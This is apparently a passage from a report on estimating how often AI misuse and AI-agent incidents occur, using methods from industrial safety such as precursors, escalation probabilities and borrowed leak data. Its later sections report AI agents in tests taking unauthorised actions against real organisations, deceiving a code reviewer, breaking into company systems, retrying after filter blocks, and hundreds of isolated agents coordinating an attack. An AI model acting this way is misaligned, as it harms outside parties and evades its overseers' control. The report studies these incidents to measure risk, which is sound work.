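All four classifiers would appear highly accurate in a test on equal numbers of real cases and harmless conversations. In use, harmless conversations outnumber real cases so heavily that wrongly flagging a tiny fraction of them can account for every flag. OpenAI illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

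OpenAI's figures are low enough for this to matter. If 0.01% is the uncorrected share of messages flagged for psychosis or mania, one false alarm in every 10,000 harmless messages would account for it. The share of users, 0.07%, could be even more sensitive to false alarms. ChatGPT users sent an average of about 26 messages a week in July 2025. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, one false alarm in every 37,000 messages could produce the whole 0.07%, provided that each fell on a different person. The estimates may be right, but nobody can judge them without the error rates.

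For common events, the exact specificity hardly matters. If the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and flags 5% of conversations, the true share is 6.2% at a specificity of 99.95% and 6.1% at 99.9%. For very rare misuse, the method fails. Suppose one conversation in a million involves a serious attempt to build a weapon. At a specificity of 99.95%, the classifier would produce about 500 false alarms per million conversations and catch an average of 0.8 real cases. If such attempts became ten times as common, flags per million would rise from about 501 to 508, which is well within chance variation.

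Specificity is also hard to measure precisely enough. If reviewers run the classifier on 10,000 conversations known to be harmless and it wrongly flags five, the estimated specificity is 99.95%. But the 95% Poisson interval for five events runs from 1.6 to 11.7, so with a flagged share of 0.1%, the true share could be anywhere from zero to 0.105%.

A cheaper way is to have people read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If 200 out of 400 turn out to be real cases, about half of all flags are real, with a margin of five percentage points either way. The true share is then

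0.1% × 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.063%,

with a range of about 0.056% to 0.069%. Reading 400 conversations thus does far more for the estimate than testing 10,000 harmless ones. The range still takes the sensitivity of 80% as given. If the classifier in fact caught only 40% of real cases, the true share would be twice as high.

### Flagged requests and actual harm

Even a correctly flagged request may harm nobody. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 560 used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in. Some of that malware may never have reached a victim, and some may have caused damage that Anthropic could not see.

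Influence operations vary just as much in impact, which researchers rate on a scale from posts nobody notices to effects on national politics. OpenAI put the Chinese campaigns in the lowest category because most of the posts it found attracted little or no attention. Politicians in several countries commented publicly on the Russian operation's claims, and OpenAI then gave it the second-highest rating. A count of banned operations would give each of them the same weight.

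Counts of harm based on usage logs can also be too high. According to CNA, the operators of the Russian campaign wrote internal reports about their successes and asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. Anyone who counted harms from those conversations would have included events that the campaign did not cause.

Errors in the other direction, where the count is too low, can be larger. In one case from an Anthropic threat report, criminals broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to roughly 200 customer organisations. Counting cases would treat all of these thefts as one incident.

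### Offenders who move and adapt

An offender whom one company bans can move to another, unlike a flange, which stays where the operator installed it. OpenAI notes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work. They can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, so no developer has a log of their activity. OpenAI reports that China's "cyber special operations" emphasise Chinese open-weight models.

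A misuse rate from one company's logs can be correct for that company but a poor measure of the risk to the public. Suppose a chatbot has 100 fraudsters among its users and the developer bans 60 of them. If ten give up and 50 switch to an open-weight model, the developer's misuse rate falls by 60%, but the number of active fraudsters falls by only 10%.

Adding up the figures from several companies would count some offenders more than once and still miss those who use only open-weight models. Capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two lists, would be unreliable. Anthropic shares intelligence with industry partners, so an offender on one company's list becomes more likely to appear on another's.

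Offenders also react to detection. Anthropic says that sophisticated ones continuously test its safeguards and try to get around its detection measures. This makes the classifier's sensitivity a moving target. In the example with 625 real cases per million conversations, suppose that offenders adapt until the classifier catches 40% of them instead of 80%. It now flags 250 real cases and 500 harmless conversations, or 0.075% of the total. A developer that still assumes a sensitivity of 80% would calculate

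(0.00075 + 0.9995 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9995 − 1) = 0.00031, or 0.031%,

and would conclude that misuse had halved when it had not changed at all.

Buying a better gas detector does not make a leaking flange harder to detect, although equipment can become harder to inspect for other reasons. Engineers can therefore reuse a detection rate for years, whereas a developer would have to keep remeasuring its own as offenders change their behaviour. This problem is probably smaller for harms without an offender. Most people in a mental-health crisis have less reason to hide it from a classifier than a fraudster has to hide a fraud, so log-based rates are more trustworthy for distress than for deliberate misuse.

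### What outside auditors would need

An auditor who receives only the flagged conversations can check how many are real cases, but not how many the classifier missed. In the example with a true share of 0.063%, the classifier misses 125 cases among 999,000 unflagged conversations, or one in about 8,000. An auditor sampling the unflagged conversations at random would have to read roughly 80,000 to find ten missed cases.

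Auditors could reduce the work by using the classifier's scores. Most classifiers score each conversation and flag those above a threshold. Auditors could read many conversations that scored just below the threshold and a few that scored far below it, then weight the results by how common each group is. This can find more missed cases with less reading. They could also plant test conversations and see how many the classifier catches, although this measures sensitivity only to the kinds of misuse the auditors thought of.

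Auditors would also have to check the denominator. They would need the total number of conversations and users over the same period, and a list of anything the developer left out, such as business customers whose data it does not inspect. To count offenders rather than accounts, they would need to know how the developer decides that several accounts belong to the same person or campaign.

Comparisons over time would require the written definitions, every version of the classifier and the dates when either changed. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones because its tools keep evolving. Running the old and new versions on the same stored sample of conversations would show how much of a change in the measurements came from the tools.

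All of this requires access to private conversations, some about suicide or crime. Auditors could read them on the developer's premises, with names removed, and publish only totals and error rates. Anyone recalculating the rate from published figures would need at least the flagged share, the sample size, and the sensitivity and specificity with their confidence intervals.

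## Can near misses stand in for accidents?

Near misses are more common than accidents, so their frequency is easier to measure. But it becomes an accident frequency only if somebody also knows how often such an event ends in an accident:

accident frequency = precursor frequency × escalation probability.

A precursor is a near miss or fault that forms part of a known path to an accident. The escalation probability is the chance that events continue along that path to the accident. If several kinds of precursor can lead to the same accident, the analyst repeats the calculation for each and adds the results.

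Suppose, with invented figures, that an industry records 200 overfilled fuel tanks in 100,000 tank-years, and that one overfill in 500 starts a large fire. Then

200 ÷ 100,000 × 1/500 = 0.000004 fires per tank-year, or 4 cpm.

At that frequency the record would contain 0.4 fires on average, with a 67% chance of containing none. The 200 overfills, however, determine the precursor frequency to within about 15%. The figure of 1 in 500 is the weak point. If the true value could be anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, the fire frequency could be from 0.4 to 40 cpm, and counting more overfills would not narrow that range.

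### Precursors in nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a computer model of each power station to calculate the escalation probability, which here is the probability that a precursor leads to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats. In 1978 a review committee recommended that the agency analyse potentially serious precursors as they occurred. After the Three Mile Island accident the following year, the NRC set up a programme to do so, described in its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

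Each plant model contains the combinations of failures that would damage the core. The analyst enters what actually went wrong and leaves the remaining equipment at its usual probability of failing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reactor loses power from the grid. Each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 50, and if both fail, the operators fail to restore power in time in one case out of 100. The probability of core damage is then

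1/50 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.000004, or 4 in a million.

If one generator was already out of service for repair, the probability rises to 200 in a million. Real models contain many more paths and have to allow for faults that disable both generators at once.

The NRC calls an equipment fault a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least 1 in a million over the time it lasted. If the probability is at least 1 in 1,000, the precursor is "significant" and the agency reports it to Congress. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) started from 165 event reports from operators. Screeners set aside 141, and analysts examined the other 24. The report counted ten precursors for the year, including one for which no operator had filed an event report.

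For events that start with a reactor shutdown, the threshold can be higher and varies between plants. When South Texas 1 lost grid power in July 2024, the calculated probability of core damage was 4 in a million, and the NRC counted the event as a precursor. For a transformer fire at Waterford in March, the probability of core damage was 6 in a million, but the NRC did not count the event because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million.

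Analysts learn more from the precursors' probabilities than from their number. The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times the risk of each of the others. If the agency had only counted precursors, a year with one of those two could have looked safer than a year with ten minor ones.

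This approach still depends on the plant model including every important path to core damage. Core damage has been too rare for engineers to test the result directly, but they can test generators, valves and pumps separately, and the NRC uses the precursors to correct its models.

### Heinrich's ratio

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed a much simpler escalation probability in 1931. He claimed that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. If this ratio held everywhere, the escalation probability would always be 1 in 330, and a company could halve its major injuries by halving its minor accidents.

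The ratio fails when common minor events and rare disasters have different causes. Suppose a site has 990 trips and falls a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a death, and ten gas leaks, each with a 1 in 10 chance. The expected number of deaths a year is 0.099 from falls and 1 from leaks. If the site halves its falls, minor events drop by almost half, but expected deaths drop by less than 5%.

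British records suggest that this difference in causes is real. Companies must report certain "dangerous occurrences", such as an explosion or a large escape of flammable gas, even if nobody is hurt. *Learning from Dangerous Occurrences in the Chemical Industries* (Hare, Goff and Holroyd, 2015), a study for Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, examined 557 that happened at major-hazard sites between 2007 and 2013. About 30% had a direct human or organisational cause, compared with 56% of the accidents that injured or killed someone at chemical sites. Most of the dangerous occurrences happened during normal operation, but only a third of the accidents did.

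Only 347 of more than 2,200 accidents had a recorded cause, which limits the comparison. It also contains too few disasters to show directly what precedes them. It weakens the case for using injury counts to predict explosions, but a leak from a corroded pipe can still be a good precursor of a larger leak from the same kind of pipe.

The laboratory learned more about causes than about frequencies. Releases occurred most often in pipes, and the usual underlying causes were poor maintenance procedures, plant design, operating procedures and risk assessment. Inspectors attributed about half of the corrosion incidents since 2010 to ageing plant, a category that did not exist before then. Dangerous occurrences ranged from 57 to 138 a year. Chance alone cannot explain so wide a range, but changes in reporting or in the amount of equipment could.

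### AISI's 122 test runs

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) obtained a rate for one kind of AI near miss while testing how well seven AI models could attack a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some agents instead took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and deceive the person responsible for approving it. That person rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

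AISI catalogued 19 such actions in ten of 122 runs. The share of runs is

10 ÷ 122 = 8.2%, with a 95% interval from about 4.5% to 14.4%.

Dividing the 19 actions by 122 gives the average number of actions per run, not the probability that a run contains at least one. The average for all runs also hides large differences between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share | 95% interval |
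|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

If AISI had used only Mythos 5, the same behaviour would have produced about 26 such runs instead of ten. The intervals are also too narrow because they assume the runs were independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind.

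The 8.2% applies only to this test. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The task was to break into computers, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had no permitted way to succeed. Ordinary uses, such as asking an agent to book a flight, belong to a different reference class. AISI says the test conditions do not reflect how the public uses the models, and that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

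### Test incidents at other organisations

Anthropic's figures show how strongly such a rate depends on which runs are in the denominator. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company searched its own cyber tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six in which one broke into a real organisation's systems:

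6 ÷ 141,006 = 0.000043, or 43 per million runs.

Four of the six runs were repeats of one test and attacked the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents, or 21 per million runs. If all six runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 16 to 93 per million.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Dividing seven by 481 million gives 0.015 per million, almost 3,000 times lower than the July figure. The larger set includes training tasks and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking, so the July denominator is more relevant, though it is not limited to runs in which the internet was open by mistake and the agent could not reach its intended target.

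Some of these events caused harm. In one, the model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), an entry in its public monitor, covers the three original breaches together. These breaches should count as accidents in a study of unauthorised access, but at most as precursors in a study of attacks that shut down hospitals.

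Meta's disclosure of an escape in 2026 can yield a rate only if the company also reports how many comparable runs it did.

### The missing escalation probability

No accepted model gives the probability that an unauthorised action by an AI agent leads to serious harm. For the attempt on the software project, an analyst would need at least three probabilities: that the reviewer approves the code, that other people install it before anyone notices, and that the affected systems are important enough for the damage to be serious. If each could be from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, the escalation probability could be from 1 in a million to 1 in 8. The upper limit is 125,000 times the lower one, whereas for AISI's test rate it is about three times the lower one.

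*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* has a term for this probability and proposes a way to measure it. If faulty actions always cause harm once a system carries them out, the escalation probability equals the probability that the system carries them out. A company could then estimate it by testing how quickly staff detect and stop faulty actions. But AISI's agents carried out 19 unauthorised actions without any known harm, so the assumption that such actions always cause harm does not hold for them.

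The framework's numbers are illustrative. Its main example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a software error. The calculation sets the escalation probability at 0.9 and the maximum loss at $500 million, which gives a failure probability of 0.98. This treats one loss as if it were the average over many deployments. With an escalation probability of 0.5, the same method would give a failure probability of 1.76, which is impossible. The framework identifies what analysts need to measure, but they cannot estimate those values from one accident.

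### What staged tests could measure

Developers can recreate the conditions of an incident in a simulation and run the simulation many times. Anthropic did this with an impossible hacking task and recorded how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

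The result for Mythos 5 is about four times its rate in AISI's tests. Anthropic warns that its rates are probably inflated, because the program running the simulation actively tried to bring out bad behaviour. The models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they treated the situation as at least partly fake, which it was. Anthropic also does not know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. That information is essential, because

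accident frequency in use = frequency of the conditions × share of cases with a harmful action × escalation probability.

A staged test measures only how often the staged conditions lead to a harmful action. To estimate how often those conditions arise in real use, a developer would have to search its usage logs for impossible tasks and unclear permissions.

Tests can also supply parts of the escalation probability by measuring how well safeguards work, much as engineers test backup generators. Anthropic applied a filter from its programming product to the records of its three original incidents. The filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of an internal research model's. A separate classifier for cyberattacks would have stopped all three incidents.

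Turning these shares into a probability is harder than it is for a generator, because an agent can try again. In limited tests, Mythos 5 often responded to a block with a similar action. If a filter stops 66% of attempts and an agent makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.66⁵ = 0.87, or 87%.

This probably overstates the danger, because repeated attempts resemble one another and the product alerts the user after three consecutive blocks. Anthropic expects the filter to stop most such behaviour. A realistic test would let the agent continue after each block and record whether it eventually succeeds.

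Researchers could test human safeguards too, for example by submitting suspicious but harmless code to projects that had agreed to take part. If reviewers caught all 300 submissions, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate would be 1%. Nobody can safely stage the final step, in which real systems fail and people are harmed, so that part of the estimate would still depend on past cyberattacks and expert judgement.

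### What a shared near-miss log would have to record

A shared log could help estimate both the precursor frequency and the escalation probability, but only if it contained more than descriptions of alarming events. The 2026 cases suggest that it would need at least the following.

| Information | Why analysts need it |
|---|---|
| The accident that could have followed | A break-in can be an accident in itself or a precursor of something worse |
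| All comparable runs, including uneventful ones | These provide the exposure |
| Model version, task, internet access and active safeguards | Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unauthorised actions at AISI |
| What stopped the event, and which safeguards remained | An event stopped by the last safeguard came closer to an accident than one stopped by the first |
| Connections between runs | Later agents may reuse what earlier ones left behind |
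| How staff found the event, and which records they searched | Anthropic's first search missed an incident |

Voluntary reports, such as those NASA collects from pilots, would leave out the uneventful runs. The log would also need to record the version of any detection system used, because a change in detection can change the count. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during an incident, because the model's written reasoning described the situation as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

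Chemical plants show how hard such a log is to maintain. *Avoiding Engineering Catastrophe* (Clay, Kidd and colleagues, 2019) explains that Britain's legal definition of a dangerous occurrence is much narrower than what many companies call a near miss. HSE estimates that employers report about half of non-fatal injuries, but it has no such estimate for dangerous occurrences. Its database offers 35 options for the direct cause of an event, but an analysis of leaks and similar events found only 464 usable records, 45 of which involved ageing plant. When the records were divided by type of equipment, many categories contained a single event.

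Clay and colleagues expect elaborate new industry-wide data-sharing schemes to fail, and recommend making better use of existing records. AI developers are well placed to follow this advice because they can store complete transcripts of what their agents did. Engineers can rarely reconstruct a minor leak they overlooked ten years ago, but a developer that keeps its transcripts can write a new definition of a near miss and search years of old runs for events nobody noticed at the time.

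## Do past frequencies carry over to new AI systems?

Most of the transcripts an AI developer can search for near misses will come from models it has since replaced. The failure frequencies of those models are useful for a new system only if it fails in much the same ways and about as often. Engineers face a similar problem when they install familiar equipment in a new setting, and they have developed ways to adjust the old frequencies.

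### Offshore leaks applied on land

Applying offshore leak frequencies unchanged to the European gas companies' pressure-reduction stations gives a prediction of 182 leaks from holes wider than 5 mm, but the stations recorded only 41 incidents. Acton and colleagues expected an overestimate because onshore stations typically handle dry, non-corrosive gas in a milder environment. They therefore derived a modification factor, a number that converts a frequency from one setting to another.

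To find it, they compared offshore leak frequencies for pipes with those that HSE uses on land. The offshore figures were about four times as high for the narrowest pipes and 16 times as high for the widest. A curve through these ratios gives

onshore frequency = offshore frequency ÷ (1.01 × D^0.4),

where *D* is the diameter of the pipe in millimetres. For a 100 mm pipe the divisor is 6.4. For vessels it is 10.8.

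With these factors, the prediction for pressure-reduction stations falls from 182 to 37, close to the 41 on record. This match is some evidence for the factors because they came from HSE's values and not from the companies' own incidents. But the test uses the equipment list of a single station and leaves out small holes. Including every hole above 1 mm raises the prediction to 146.

The factors work less well for compressor stations. A station with two compressors had 0.011 incidents a year, but the adjusted frequencies predict only 0.0022 for the larger holes and 0.0090 for all holes. The correction that fits one type of installation therefore underestimates incidents at another.

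In *Hazardous Materials Release and Accident Frequencies for Process Plant*, Taylor (2006) examined when the Purple Book's values apply and proposed modification factors for non-standard uses. For pipes, an assessor works through a checklist of causes such as corrosion. Taylor included only the most common causes because rarer ones are harder to quantify, so the method is least helpful for plants whose main danger is unusual.

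### Borrowed data for hydrogen

Hydrogen installations have few recorded leaks. Researchers at Sandia, an American government laboratory, needed leak frequencies to help decide how far hydrogen tanks should be from people and buildings. *Analyses to Support Development of Risk-Informed Separation Distances for Hydrogen Codes* (LaChance, Houf and colleagues, 2009) combined published figures from the chemical, compressed gas, nuclear and offshore industries with a small, confidential hydrogen record.

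Their model assumes that larger leaks are rarer in a regular way:

log(frequency) = a + b × log(leak area ÷ pipe area).

They first estimated *a* and *b* from the other industries' figures, then used the result as a prior and updated it with the hydrogen record, much as an analyst updates a gamma prior. For pipes, they had 60 published frequencies and a hydrogen record with no leaks. The record's upper bound of 19 cpm per metre implies about 160,000 metre-years of experience.

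| Pipe leak | Median before hydrogen data | Median after | 90% range before | 90% range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the pipe's area | 11 cpm | 0.95 cpm | 0.8 to 140 cpm | 0.09 to 6.1 cpm |
| Complete rupture | 0.32 cpm | 0.15 cpm | 0.008 to 12 cpm | 0.005 to 2.5 cpm |

All values are per metre of pipe. The median for the smaller leak fell almost twelvefold, because at 11 cpm the 160,000 metre-years on record should have contained about 1.8 such leaks, and there were none. The median for ruptures only halved, because at 0.32 cpm the same record would have contained 0.05 ruptures on average, so finding none was weak evidence of a lower rate. The estimate for ruptures, the most dangerous failure, therefore still comes mostly from other industries.

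Those industries' figures are not fully independent. LaChance and colleagues used both the Purple Book and the COVO study, but the Purple Book took some of its values from COVO. The published pipe figures covered only leaks of 1% of the pipe's area or more, so the figures for smaller leaks came from extending the straight line. For the smallest leaks, the update lowered the median from 360 to 7.1 cpm, a drop that may reflect the extrapolation more than the behavior of hydrogen.

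Brooks and Ehrhart (2020), in *Bayesian Leak Frequency Methodology*, later tried to reproduce the calculation. The published model did not converge (its simulation never reached a stable answer), and they found one necessary step only in the original computer files. They also asked whether hydrocarbon data should inform hydrogen estimates at all, and how to tell when there is enough hydrogen data to do without it.

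### What later hydrogen data showed

Kodoth, Aoyama and colleagues estimated 0.16 leaks per station per year at Japanese filling stations, based on 26 reported accidents, almost all of them leaks (*Leak Frequency Analysis for Hydrogen-based Technology using Bayesian and Frequentist Methods*). Sandia's method gives 0.20. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures mainly describe very small leaks, so the comparison does not test the estimated frequency of ruptures.

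Leak rates at older stations predicted those at newer stations, which ran at twice the pressure, less well. Data from the 35 megapascal (MPa) stations gave an estimate of 0.24 leaks per station per year, but the 70 MPa stations had 13 leaks in 6,334 days, or 0.75 a year. Combining the two gave 0.42. The 0.75 figure is probably too high. Every station in the calculation had leaked at least once, including one with two leaks in 11 days of observation, so stations without leaks seem to have been left out.

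An unsuitable source can also distort a whole risk assessment. LaChance and colleagues had no hydrogen data for filters, and the figures they borrowed gave a median rupture frequency of 4,400 cpm, compared with 6.2 cpm for hydrogen valves. Louie, Ehrhart and Brooks report in *Updated Filter Leak Frequencies for Use in Risk Assessments* that filters consistently dominated the risk calculated by earlier versions of HyRAM+, Sandia's risk software. After they re-examined which source data applied to filters and added more data, the new frequencies were closer to those of other components.

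Analysts still disagree about which databases to borrow frequencies from. *A New Method to Quantify the Leakage Scenarios (Frequencies and Flowrates)* (2023) describes a European project in which experts gave very different frequencies for the same categories of leak, largely because they had chosen different databases. In *Reliability and safety analysis* (2024), Johnsrud, Skaret-Thoresen and colleagues recommend the HCRD, HyRAM+ or both as the best available sources for hydrogen-fuelled ships. They caution that hydrogen leaks easily because its molecules are small, and that ships differ from oil platforms in equipment size and inspection rules.

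A dedicated database, HyCReD, now records hydrogen failures and the number of similar components on site. *Statistics, Lessons Learned, and Recommendations* (2024) analysed its first 40 events. In *A Framework for Transforming Process Control System Data*, Schaad, Tiebe and Groth (2025) found that the risk assessments behind current hydrogen codes still used generic data from other industries.

### What would have to stay the same

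Even this imperfect transfer works only because most of the properties that determine how a flange leaks stay the same when it carries hydrogen. The flange is still made of steel, engineers can still measure its load, and it still leaks when a gasket ages or someone tightens the bolts badly. Hydrogen adds dangers, such as making some steels brittle, but engineers can test for them in a laboratory.

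For an AI system, the closest equivalents are its task, permissions, model family and safeguards.

| AI system | Rough equivalent for a flange | Why a change matters |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Load | A low failure rate at booking flights is weak evidence about hacking tests |
| Permissions | What the pipe connects to | An agent needs access to a payment system before it can misdirect a payment |
| Model family | Material | In Anthropic's staged test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in 33% |
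| Safeguards | Shut-off valves | Anthropic's filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, but 7% of an internal research model's |

The model family is the weakest equivalent. Engineers can look up the strength of a grade of steel, but two models that share a product name may not behave alike.

The filter's results also show why a simple modification factor may fail. The filter would have let through 34% of Mythos 5's actions and 93% of the internal model's. An analyst who measured the filter on Mythos 5 and applied the result to the internal model would therefore underestimate the remaining harmful actions by a factor of 2.7. The two models' actions came from different incidents, so the circumstances may explain part of the gap, but an analyst transferring the result would also face differences in circumstances.

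### How quickly the record goes out of date

Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted 17 changes in the leading AI model between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. Companies may keep using a model long after it loses the lead, but the short tenure limits how much experience anyone can gather with the most capable systems while they are still the most capable. If a leading model caused one serious incident every 100 days on average, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in seven weeks.

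An analyst can get around this by pooling several models, but then has to decide how much the old ones should count. Suppose, with invented figures, that the previous model failed 40 times in a million tasks and the new one has failed three times in 20,000, or 150 times per million. Adding the records together gives

(40 + 3) ÷ (1,000,000 + 20,000) = 42 failures per million tasks.

If each old task counts only one hundredth as much as a new one, the result is

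(0.4 + 3) ÷ (10,000 + 20,000) = 113 per million.

The weight given to the old record thus changes the answer almost threefold. A developer could base this weight on evidence by running the same tests on several past models and checking how well each model's results predicted the next model's. Otherwise, the developer has to choose the weight by judgement.

### Models for a changing rate

Engineers expect a new product to fail less often as they find and fix its faults. They describe this with a reliability-growth curve, of which a common form is

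N(t) = a × t^b,

where *N(t)* is the number of failures up to time *t*. If *b* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If it is below 1, the product is improving, and if it is above 1, the product is getting worse. The current rate is the slope of the curve, which equals *b* times the average rate so far.

Suppose a product has failed 20 times by day 100 and 40 times by day 400. Failures doubled while the time quadrupled, so *b* is 0.5. The average rate over the 400 days is 0.1 failures a day, but the current rate is 0.05, so using the average would double the estimated risk.

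With few failures, it is hard to tell whether the rate is changing. Kodoth and colleagues fitted two kinds of curve to the Japanese leaks. The lognormal curve put the peak leak rate 10 to 11 months after a station opened, while the other was almost flat. A lognormal curve always rises and then falls, so the peak may come from the choice of curve.

Reliability-growth curves also assume that people keep using the product in the same way. This assumption is doubtful for a general-purpose AI model, because a new version may fix old faults while gaining abilities that lead people to give it riskier work. For example, the curve could show steady improvement in answering questions just as users begin to let the model manage their bank accounts.

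A new capability can also create a type of event that has no history. Before AI agents could act on the internet, no record described one breaking into another company's servers. The lack of recorded cases was no evidence that such break-ins would be rare, because the relevant exposure was also zero. When exposure *T* is zero, the 95% upper bound of 3/*T* is infinite, and a billion harmless conversations with chatbots that had no internet access would not lower it.

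### One event or 700?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. An analyst could record this in a database as one event or as 700.

The choice depends on how independently the agents acted. Let *r* be the correlation between the behaviour of any two agents, where 0 means that one agent's behaviour gives no information about another's and 1 means that they always do the same thing. Correlation makes the average of *n* agents vary more from one trial to the next, multiplying its variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. The *n* agents therefore provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

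effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Correlation *r* | Effective sample size of 700 agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 700 |
| 0.01 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed 1/*r*, so with *r* = 0.5, even a million agents would count as two. The correlation in the Hugging Face attack is unknown, and a single incident is not enough to estimate it. It was probably high, since the agents exchanged messages about what they were doing, but it was below 1, because about 500 agents did not join.

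For example, suppose a developer has run 1,000 tests with 1,200 agents each, and only one test led to an attack, by 700 agents. Counting agents gives 700 failures in 1.2 million agent-runs, or 583 per million. If the agents were independent, the 95% interval would extend only about 8% either way. Counting tests instead gives one attack in 1,000, with a 95% interval from one in 40,000 to one in about 180. The interval based on agents is much too narrow, because another 1,000 tests could easily produce no attacks, or three.

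The Hugging Face case should therefore count as one event in estimates of how often such attacks happen. The number of agents belongs in the estimate of consequences, just as an offshore database records a large leak once, along with how much gas escaped.

Dependence between systems also weakens the evidence from a record without failures. If 30,000 systems run for a year without failing, but the correlation between them is only 0.01, they count as about 100 independent systems. This would raise the 95% upper bound from 0.0001 to 0.03 failures per system per year. The formula describes averages and is only a rough guide to records without failures, but it shows that a large number of copies may add little evidence.

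### Products that change less

Frequencies may carry over much better for narrow AI products. A robotaxi has one task, controls one car and meets similar hazards every day. Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes was almost the same in the IIHS study, which ended in 2024, as in the company's own figures up to June 2026. The two periods overlap and the methods differ, so this is only modest evidence that a record can remain useful as a fleet grows.

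A hospital that uses AI to read X-rays could keep the same version for years. The error rate could still change if the hospital bought a different scanner or began to treat different patients, but staff would know about both changes and could check their effect.

Restricting a system's permissions can limit the ways it can fail, even when the underlying model changes. If a shop's chatbot can only look up delivery dates, replacing its model may change how often it gives a wrong date but cannot enable it to issue refunds. The shop would need to re-estimate the rate of a familiar failure, rather than look for entirely new types of failure.

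A company can check whether its failure rate is stable by splitting its failure record by version. Suppose four versions each perform a million independent tasks and fail 12, 9, 14 and 10 times. Chance alone could easily produce these differences, so the average of about 11 failures per million is a reasonable starting estimate for the fifth version. If the counts were 12, 9, 41 and 3, chance could not plausibly explain the differences. The average would be about 16, but the company would have little reason to expect the fifth version's rate to be close to that.

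## Where do AI risk models get their frequencies now?

Few AI products have a published failure record long enough to split by version, so people who build quantitative AI risk models must get their frequencies elsewhere. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) names three possible sources. Experiments, such as benchmark tests, show what an AI system can do, but not how often anyone will use it to cause harm. Incident records suffer from selective reporting and seldom show what the AI contributed. Experts can fill the gaps, but they struggle to give informed estimates without data.

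Jackson and colleagues describe one method that sorts risks into broad bands instead of using exact frequencies. Another method, which some of them proposed, estimates whether a cyber threat crosses a set risk threshold. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to effects and gives a probability for each link, but there is little historical data on which to base those probabilities.

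### A ransomware model step by step

One of the most detailed published attempts comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks and published the full working for one of them. In that model, gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software. They steal the company's data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The expected harm is

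gangs × attempts per gang per year × probability of success × harm per successful attack.

The first three terms give a frequency, the number of successful attacks a year. The team first estimated each term for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. The low and high values are meant as 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Input | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
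| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Probability of success | – | 6.4% | – |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

With the harm per attack rounded to $0.8 million, the best guesses give

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year, from 128 successful attacks.

The recovery cost is the input closest to a measurement. It comes from a survey by the security firm Sophos, in which companies of about this size reported an average of $638,000. To estimate the ransom, the team treated a reported average payment of $106,000 as a median, multiplied it by about five because the mean had been five times the median in an earlier survey, and assumed that 30% of victims pay.

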